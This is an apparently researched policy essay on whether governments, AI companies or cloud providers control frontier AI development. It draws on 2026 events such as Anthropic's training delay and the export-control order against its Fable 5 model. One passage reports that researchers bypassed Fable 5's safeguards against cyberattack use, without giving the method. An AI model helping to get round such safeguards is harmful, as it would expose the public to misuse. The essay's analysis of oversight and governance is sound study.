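The best recent evidence that firms still set their own pace came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). More than 100 technical staff moved from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

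Amodei presented all this as voluntary, so Anthropic had apparently made two of the four decisions itself: what to train and when to release. But a government has little reason to overrule a company for being careful. A harder test is whether a firm can go ahead when the government wants it to wait, and in June neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went ahead. The delay shows that Washington lets firms be more cautious than it requires, which is not enough to show that they are in charge.

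*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the pause eleven days after its stock market debut and that its shares rose. This is only weak evidence against the objection that commercial pressure makes restraint impossible, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models. Karpf had pointed out in September that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale.

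Amodei accepts that competition can lower standards but believes it can also raise them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His account of hiring is believable, but it is much less certain that a competitor would give up six weeks of training to avoid losing recruits.

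Anthropic's reason for the delay partly supports critics who think private firms are too easy to steal from. The company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), and it needed the time chiefly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It did not think its defences were good enough for the next model, but to its credit, it acted before any known incident.

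The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of how much time the training delay gained. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Much of the progress toward a stronger model continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does not stop.

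Another of Anthropic's measures, a waiting period, could do more because it applies again to each new model. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period when AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

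All these figures are very uncertain, and they come from a group that favours an international slowdown. They also measure time rather than safety. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

Still, the estimate suggests that one firm alone can do little to slow the field. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's own account, so a firm that stopped for much longer would probably just lose its lead. Bostrom sees the same problem when several companies compete, because if one refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it. He is neutral about whether there should be one AGI company or many. A single company would be freer to pause if the government held back its competitors, but this would also concentrate power in a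 private monopoly that voters had not chosen.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But both think the government should be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland expects this power to cause many problems but prefers it to trusting companies to judge their own risks in the public interest.

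## The view that firms will own and governments will direct

Amodei and Lifland would both leave AI companies in private hands but let the government stop them. In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, predicted that the United States would move towards this kind of arrangement, which they called soft nationalization. As national security worries grew, the government would take control of the frontier developers one measure at a time, but shareholders would still own the companies. Cheng and Katzke predicted this without recommending it.

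### Why they doubted a single project

Cheng and Katzke agreed with Aschenbrenner that national security would draw the government in, but they did not expect a new Manhattan Project. Frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and a workforce of tens of thousands, unlike any industry a government had nationalised. Several leading laboratories belonged to companies such as Google and Meta, which were worth more than $1 trillion each and had built their long-term plans around AI. Taking over the laboratories alone would wreck those plans, and the companies would resist. American policymakers also tended to believe that private competition had given the country its lead.

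Their most important reason was that the government would not need to own anything. It could probably address its security concerns more cheaply with orders, contracts and licences, and would fully nationalize firms only as a last resort.

The point about size applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, since a government could take over either one without breaking up a larger company. Buying either would be expensive, however. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Such prices make a purchase unlikely, but they would not hinder the uncompensated seizure that Ackerman wants.

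Some early readers raised a harder objection. If officials came to believe that superintelligence would decide the future of civilization, they would get around the legal and financial problems and nationalize AI firms, or do something very like it. The reply was that a government can control AI without owning it, and probably wants only certain kinds of control. That is a good answer if officials mainly want to keep a model away from hackers and foreign customers. It is weaker if they think the next model could win a war, because they would then want to make all four decisions themselves. Under the emergency statute, officials made all four decisions for Bexley, so it was private in name only.

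### The levers

Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of "policy levers", measures that a government could use to gain influence over a developer. Each set ranges from mild to drastic measures, and most sets affect one of the four decisions.

| Decision | Milder levers | Stronger levers |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | Developers report large training runs; agencies commission particular systems | The government approves large runs, allocates computing power or bans a line of research |
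| Who holds the weights | Developers meet security standards and undergo government audits | The government owns the computing clusters or merges a laboratory's team into an agency |
| When to release | Officials get early access to a model | A developer needs a licence to deploy a model for certain purposes |
| Who may use it | Developers report major customers and check identities | Officials approve customers, or one agency becomes the only distributor |

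A few levers don't fit this scheme. Government directors or a majority shareholding could influence all four decisions, while a windfall tax would take money without changing any of them. Monitoring doesn't change them by itself either, but officials have to know about a training run to stop it.

### How the forecast has done

The main prediction, that there would be no single government project, has held so far, but Aschenbrenner's rival forecast has two years left.

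Cheng and Katzke also expected government involvement to "only escalate" as models improved. Involvement has grown, but not steadily. The Trump administration cancelled Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025, but in June 2026 it forced Fable 5 offline and then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described that request as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

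By September the public policy had softened again. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Trump called the one-page voluntary pact "morally binding", and Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. Both developments fit the private-control view better than this one.

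Government approval of customers is the clearest success among the levers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed GPT-5.6 customers and received feedback on them. Access began with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Government shareholdings in the frontier developers are still only being discussed, and there is no public sign of government-appointed directors or of compulsory permits for using large amounts of computing power.

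The most doubtful prediction seems to be that the United States would not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration had asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused. Two days later, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputed such accounts.

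If VandeHei is right, the government slowed at least one line of research without a treaty. Cheng and Katzke had allowed for limits on work that carried substantial risk and offered little advantage, but code-breaking gives an intelligence agency a large advantage. In their defence, one branch of cryptography is a small part of frontier development.

### Stages and triggers

The Cairo Review divides the escalation into three stages. The first is visibility, in which officials learn what developers are doing through compulsory reports, model tests and the disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which developers need official agreement for certain releases, for publishing weights or for serving certain users. The third is operational integration, in which military and intelligence agencies depend on the models, some development becomes classified, and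 the government directs part of a company's capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

In peacetime, Bexley might first have to tell a ministry about its next training run. Later it would need permission to sell the model to a foreign bank, and then it would have to reserve a third of its computers for a classified version. Its shareholders would own the company throughout. The essay compares the likely result to the American defence industry, where private contractors hold security clearances and the government gets priority in an emergency.

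The US government has not followed these stages in order. The federal reporting requirement, a first-stage measure, ended in 2025, yet GPT-5.6 went through something like the second stage a year later. The essay also reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, which is part of the third stage. The stages are therefore more useful for describing how much control the government has than for predicting when it will take more.

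Four triggers could push Washington to the third stage or beyond:

1. A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that a general release would be unsafe.
2. Officials learn about a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
3. The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access and the right to override a developer's limits, the issue behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.
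4. A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American advantage.

The encryption findings seem to fit the first trigger. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He says the government responded with a request rather than a seizure. One possible reason is that the companies came forward themselves, so officials never lost track of the work.

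### Control without law

A related argument from March 2025 is that officials may not need a statute or even a formal order to direct AI firms. In this scenario, two officials visit each leading laboratory. They politely explain that their bosses would like to follow progress towards AGI, and that they hope to keep Congress and the president out of it. The company cooperates to avoid a public fight, and because laws on exporting military technology are broad enough to make a court case risky. The officials can ask for more as AGI gets closer, and they stay involved until the government takes formal control, if it ever does.

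OpenAI's behaviour over GPT-5.6 fits this account well. The company did not want a staggered release but agreed to one, and it sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Altman later said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and citing the June executive order, which rules out compulsory licensing. The denial may be legally accurate, but it does not explain why OpenAI waited.

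Much more government direction may be happening out of public view. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models but doesn't name them, so outsiders cannot check how much control this amounts to.

The Fable 5 case shows the limits of the government's informal power. Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the government then issued a formal order and had the model blocked within hours, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. If OpenAI agreed to the government's request because it feared a similar order, as the Center for American Progress suspects, that informal power still depends on law.

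The order in the Fable 5 dispute covered two models, but the way the dispute ended also gave officials some say over later ones. How much is unclear. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Breaking these commitments would give the Commerce Department a reason to bring the restrictions back.

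### Regulation or direction

The American government heavily regulates drug companies and many other industries, but this is not usually called nationalisation. Readers raised this problem when Cheng and Katzke published their thesis, and the reply conceded that "soft nationalization" was a poor name for the monitoring levers. The forecast is also weak, because a prediction that counts every reporting rule as a success is hard to prove wrong.

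A better test is whether officials make a decision themselves or set a rule and leave the decision to the company. Bexley still chooses its other customers if a statute forbids it to sell its model in a hostile country, but not if an official crosses names off its customer list. By this test, the government was directing OpenAI during the GPT-5.6 preview, but the September accord is not direction.

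Control through case-by-case decisions may not last. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the government had no published criteria and no appeal process. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the system "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Because no legislature has to agree, officials can build such a system quickly, and a new president can quickly drop it. The Cairo Review expects crises to prompt demands for clearer legal powers. It also warns that unpredictable intervention makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, since Washington cannot cut off access to them. Some European lawmakers have already called Washington's power over access a "kill switch", Sobhan reported.

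A treaty partner would have similar doubts. Phone calls from the White House might persuade American companies to respect a limit on training, but the partner could not see those calls or count on the next president to make them. An implementing law would at least be public and harder to abandon quietly.

### Cloud providers as a third holder of control

Soft nationalization describes a contest between governments and developers, but both may depend on the companies that own the computers. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and was hosting its models when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials. Although Amazon gave the warning, the government made the decision, and the shutdown then affected Amazon's own cloud service, as The Next Web (2026) pointed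 out.

A cloud provider has more direct power when it can take the computers away. In May 2026 Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a large data centre, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also develops competing models. Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) observed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk himself would presumably decide what counted as harm. The condition did not appear in the press release, and Fortune (2026) could not tell whether it was in the contract. The condition may hardly matter, because SpaceX could end the deal without alleging any harm. The lease lasts only 180 days, with a 90-day cancellation term after that, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

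Even so, this is mostly a power to stop things. A provider can interrupt training or cut off a service, but it can't easily tell a developer what to build, and a developer with several suppliers can move its work. Google is even less exposed because it runs its own data centres. Cloud providers probably have less control than governments or developers, except over a developer that relies heavily on one of them. They may matter more as a way for governments to apply pressure, since a government could order a cloud company to halt a training run after the developer had refused to.

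### What would separate the three views

Requests that companies accept are weak evidence, because all three views can explain them. If a developer refused a formal order, kept training or selling its model, and then won in court or made the government back down, that would be strong evidence for private control. If the government responded to a refusal by taking the weights or the company, that would support the takeover view.

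If soft nationalization is right, developers will repeatedly object to government orders, obey them and remain owned by their shareholders, and this pattern will spread to all four decisions. The Fable 5 order fits that prediction for release and use. No public case yet shows the government overriding a company's objection to decide what the company trains. The disputed encryption request comes closest. If it became known whether any company refused and what the government did next, the request would be a better test than another delayed launch.

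## Who has the money, computing power and staff

Soft nationalization is plausible partly because a government would find it hard to replace the AI companies. It would need its own computers, electricity, money and researchers. The United States could afford the computers to train a frontier model, but it owns far fewer than the companies do, and researchers would probably be harder to get than chips.

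### Who owns the computers

As late as June 2023, the leading known AI supercomputer belonged to the US government. This was Frontier, a scientific machine at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with about 38,000 AI chips and $600 million of hardware. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, the data centre that Anthropic later leased. It had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, and needed as much power as 250,000 households.

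These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built its dataset of about 500 machines for the research group Epoch AI by running automated web searches, adding systems from existing lists, and checking each candidate by hand. They included a machine if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI, and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine of its time.

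In one dataset of AI supercomputers, companies owned less than 40 percent of the total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent, and the rest had mixed ownership. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so one missing machine could change the totals noticeably. But governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so the real shift toward company ownership may be even larger.

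The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading private ones grew 2.7-fold. In early 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

Newer estimates count chips instead of supercomputers, so they can't be compared directly with older ones. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It includes the US national laboratories under "Other", without a separate figure. Governments outside the United States have supported "sovereign AI" projects, which made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies seem to own most of these projects too.

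A government that owns few chips could still train a frontier model. It could rent computing power from cloud companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. Other customers are using the rest, so a government would have to outbid them or order the cloud companies to give it priority.

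### Private and public spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes SpaceX and puts the total at up to $828 billion. By comparison, the US defence budget for the fiscal year is roughly $1 trillion.

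Federal spending on AI research is tiny by comparison. The president requested $2.8 billion for it in fiscal 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Taking the low end of the four companies' plans, the number of years of that budget needed to match one year of their spending is:

$720 billion ÷ $2.8 billion a year ≈ 257 years

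The comparison is unfair in some ways, because it compares spending on chips and buildings with spending on research, and some of the companies' money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But even if only a quarter of the companies' spending were for AI, the answer would still be 64 years.

A more serious problem is that the companies need many of their machines to serve customers. A state programme could start with one machine big enough to train a leading model. Pilz and colleagues projected from past trends that the leading supercomputer of June 2027 would contain about $25 billion of hardware. That is more than the research budget could cover, though the Pentagon might be able to pay for it.

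### The government's own machines

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion to fund an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in data centres secure enough for highly classified work. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes an official saying the new infrastructure would serve the whole federal government. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (Department of War, 2026) says regional centres would support "a strategic training core". MeriTalk gives a larger figure, $46 billion, for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal".

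This is the best public evidence that the US government may want to be able to train large models itself. The $29.5 billion would cover the hardware of the projected 2027 leader, but it would also have to pay for buildings at several sites and for smaller computers that troops can move. The plan also depends on Congress, because it is part of a $350 billion request separate from the normal annual defence budget. Even at $29.5 billion a year, the Pentagon would need 24 years to match one year of the four companies' spending.

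Some other large defence budget items have little to do with frontier AI. The same budget sought $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics (DefenseScoop, 2026), but buying drones does not give the government a laboratory that can compete with OpenAI.

Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies for work such as finding treatments for childhood cancer, managing the electricity grid and speeding up the design of nuclear weapons parts. None of the announced challenges is to train a general-purpose frontier model.

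The mission may still leave the government with better computers. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the department's AI funding at $889 million in fiscal 2026 and requests $1.97 billion for 2027. The request includes $1.2 billion for a new office to support AI supercomputers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, of which the White House lists seven. The office's $1.2 billion is more than the whole increase because the department's other AI funding would fall overall. Congress gave the office nothing for 2026. IFP, a think tank, reported that the House had signalled it would leave out the new money and that the Senate was still deliberating.

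Private companies are closely involved even here. A Department of Energy (2026) timeline lists one new machine as a partnership with the chip designer AMD and two more as partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle. The department also has money from a 2025 law to develop "state-of-the-art self-improving AI models" with private partners. But IFP puts the law's funding for civilian AI-for-science work at only $150 million, about what the four big technology companies spend on capital projects in two hours.

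All this shows what the government has chosen to buy, and it could choose differently. The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion in total for 2027, about $450 billion more than current defence spending. A Congress that agreed to an increase that large could pay for a frontier programme if it thought one was necessary.

### Staff

Money would help less with recruitment, because the government has rules about whom it can hire and what it can pay. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get offers like that, but those who do may be the ones a state programme would most want.

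A state programme could avoid the pay scale by hiring through contractors, which run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories and whose employees are not on the scale. It could also borrow staff from the companies, much as the NSA has taken in Anthropic engineers. Those engineers still work for Anthropic, though, so borrowing them does not make the government independent of the company.

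Security clearances are a bigger obstacle. Access to top-secret work normally requires American citizenship and a background investigation that can take months. American AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, so the June order cut off some of Anthropic's own staff from its newest models. A classified project would have to do without these employees, grant exceptions, or keep part of the research unclassified. Each exception might worry the officials who wanted a secure project.

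Some citizens would refuse to join a government AI project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Researchers could become more willing to work for the government during a war, but less willing if it seized their company. It is hard to guess which effect would be stronger if both happened at once.

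### What only governments can supply

The companies also depend on governments, above all for permission to build. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they expected power to become the main limit on growth. A company can pay for a power station, but it needs permits to build the station, the transmission lines and the data centre. In the United States, state and local authorities issue many of these permits, so a president cannot promise all of them.

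A developer could depend less on any one permit by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have. That would also make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would have more places to visit and might not recognise that the parts belong to a single large run.

Governments also know things that companies can't easily find out. Their intelligence agencies can investigate a rival country's laboratories and warn an American company that foreign spies are inside its network. Governments can also threaten to retaliate against a state that steals model weights, and they have secure buildings in which to keep the weights. These advantages give companies good reasons to cooperate with them.

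But governments now know less about the leading machines than they did when they owned them. Pilz and colleagues warn that officials increasingly lack data on AI infrastructure in their own countries, and suggest requiring companies to report their largest systems. They add that intelligence on other countries' computing power could help to verify an international agreement. A government would need the domestic data to comply with a treaty and the foreign intelligence to check that others were complying.

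### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the internet

People who expect a takeover often point to the large state projects of the last century. The figures below are approximate.

| Project | Cost at the time | Share of US economy in peak year | Who had the expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2 billion | 0.4 percent | University physicists, many of them refugees, and industrial firms such as DuPont |
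| Apollo, 1961–73 | $25 billion | 0.4 percent | NASA's engineers, universities and a much larger contractor workforce |
| Early internet, from 1969 | $1 million for the first main contract | Negligible | Universities and a small contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman |

The Manhattan Project cost somewhat over $30 billion in today's money, which the four technology companies spend in less than three weeks. A project's cost as a share of the economy is a better guide to what a country can afford. Spending 0.4 percent of the American economy now would come to about $125 billion a year, more than four times the AI Arsenal request and about a sixth of the four companies' capital spending. Spending on the scale of Apollo could therefore pay for a leading laboratory, but not for an industry as large as the private one.

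Each of these projects needed experts who were not on the government's payroll. The army owned the Manhattan Project's factories, but DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. So a shortage of AI researchers in the civil service does not prove that a national project would fail. The army also accepted foreigners. Enrico Fermi led the first reactor experiment before he became an American citizen. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

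However, contractors on the atomic bomb and the moon landings had little to lose by working for the government, because nobody was selling bombs or trips to the moon in competition with it. AI companies already have customers, investors and plans for the next model. The internet is a closer precedent in one way, since it later became a huge private business, but the state paid for the early work and companies took over in the 1990s. Nationalizing AI would go in the opposite direction, from private to state control, and none of these precedents shows how well that would work.

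### What would shift the balance

A financial crash could be the fastest way for the government to gain control. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders had capital spending that exceeded the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. If investors stopped paying for data centres, the government might become the only customer or lender large enough to keep some projects going, and it could demand control in return. A crash would also lower the price of chips and the pay of researchers.

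Automating AI research could weaken the staffing objection by making the companies' advantage in people matter less. If models did most of the work of designing their successors, a government with enough chips and a copy of the best weights might need only a small group of engineers with security clearances. Possession of the weights would then matter more, but officials would still have to get them from a company or train an equally good model first.

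Other changes would favour the companies. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, which would leave less for a government to rent. New government data centres take years to build, and the private ones will have grown in the meantime. A government in a hurry would therefore do better to take over the companies' computers, if the law allowed it, than to build its own.

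## Whether Washington can compel or seize a developer

American officials have four main legal tools for making an AI company do what they want. They can refuse to do business with it, restrict exports of its technology, order it to serve the government first, or take its property. In 2026 they used the first two against Anthropic and threatened to use the third.

### Refusing to buy

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in early 2026 over contract terms. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human control. In February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened that if Anthropic missed his deadline, he would either shut it out of defense work or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models on his terms. Anthropic's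 chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated its model as essential.

Anthropic still refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials normally use this label for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage or use for spying. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called its use here "legally dubious", which seems right, since the dispute was about contract terms.

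The company sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in mid-June, according to Rozenshtein. By July the two sides were in what Bove called "an uneasy truce", though the phrase described their relations, not the lawsuits.

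A developer that loses a customer, even a very large one, still makes all four decisions itself. The exclusion would have been far more serious if it had extended to Anthropic's cloud providers. Hegseth at first claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which would have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the companies that host its models. Anthropic rents nearly all its computers and could hardly have survived losing them. But procurement law seems to cover only what contractors use in their government work. The Pentagon itself also hasn't stopped working with Anthropic entirely, since the company has placed engineers at the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

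### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and the government learned of it.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. He called the weakness grave, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a borderline case involving routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts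 backed its view in an open letter, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* in Cyber Security News. Anthropic has the stronger technical argument on the public evidence, though the government has not published its own assessment.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce uses such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

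This letter covered every foreign person in the world. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within other countries, or to release it to a foreigner on American soil. Permanent residents did not count as foreign, but employees on work visas did. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why Anthropic did not try an imperfect way of screening users over the weekend.

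Commerce cited two legal grounds, and neither fits well. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process in the same section (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

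The other ground was a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence. It applies to a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, so it is a strange basis for cutting off Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual reason to worry about those countries. The law firm found no precedent for a worldwide ban based on that concern.

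A deeper problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens a file containing a model's weights, and those weights are controlled, she has received the technology. A Canadian accountant who asks the same model to check a spreadsheet receives only the corrected spreadsheet and never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

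Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call his session a release. The export bureau's past positions support this. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under those controls, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

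The government could answer in two ways. The first is that access can leak part of the technology, because rivals can question a model many thousands of times and train their own on its replies, a method called distillation. But engineers can also partly reconstruct source code from the finished program that a customer runs, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. The second and better answer comes from Rozenshtein, who suggests that a reply might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for, say, building a cyberweapon. This would avoid the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the reply. But it would justify blocking only certain replies, and the letter restricted two whole models without mentioning replies.

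Commerce would have its strongest legal case for controlling the weights, which are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, but it would have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have fixed the problem.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised officials early access to important new models, staff to work beside the government's testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. So although the government withdrew the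 order, it ended June with more access to Anthropic's future models than it had at the start.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a company that sues in the future would generally have to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that they judged the risk badly.

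### Requests with an order behind them

The Fable 5 letter was still in force when OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick warned Sam Altman not to release the model without prior approval. OpenAI then launched a limited preview, which it called a "short-term step".

No known law required that approval, and the June executive order made sharing new models with officials voluntary. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer shows that the official in charge of export controls saw the Anthropic letter as a warning to other companies. It doesn't prove that OpenAI acted in June out of fear of an export letter, since Kessler spoke afterwards.

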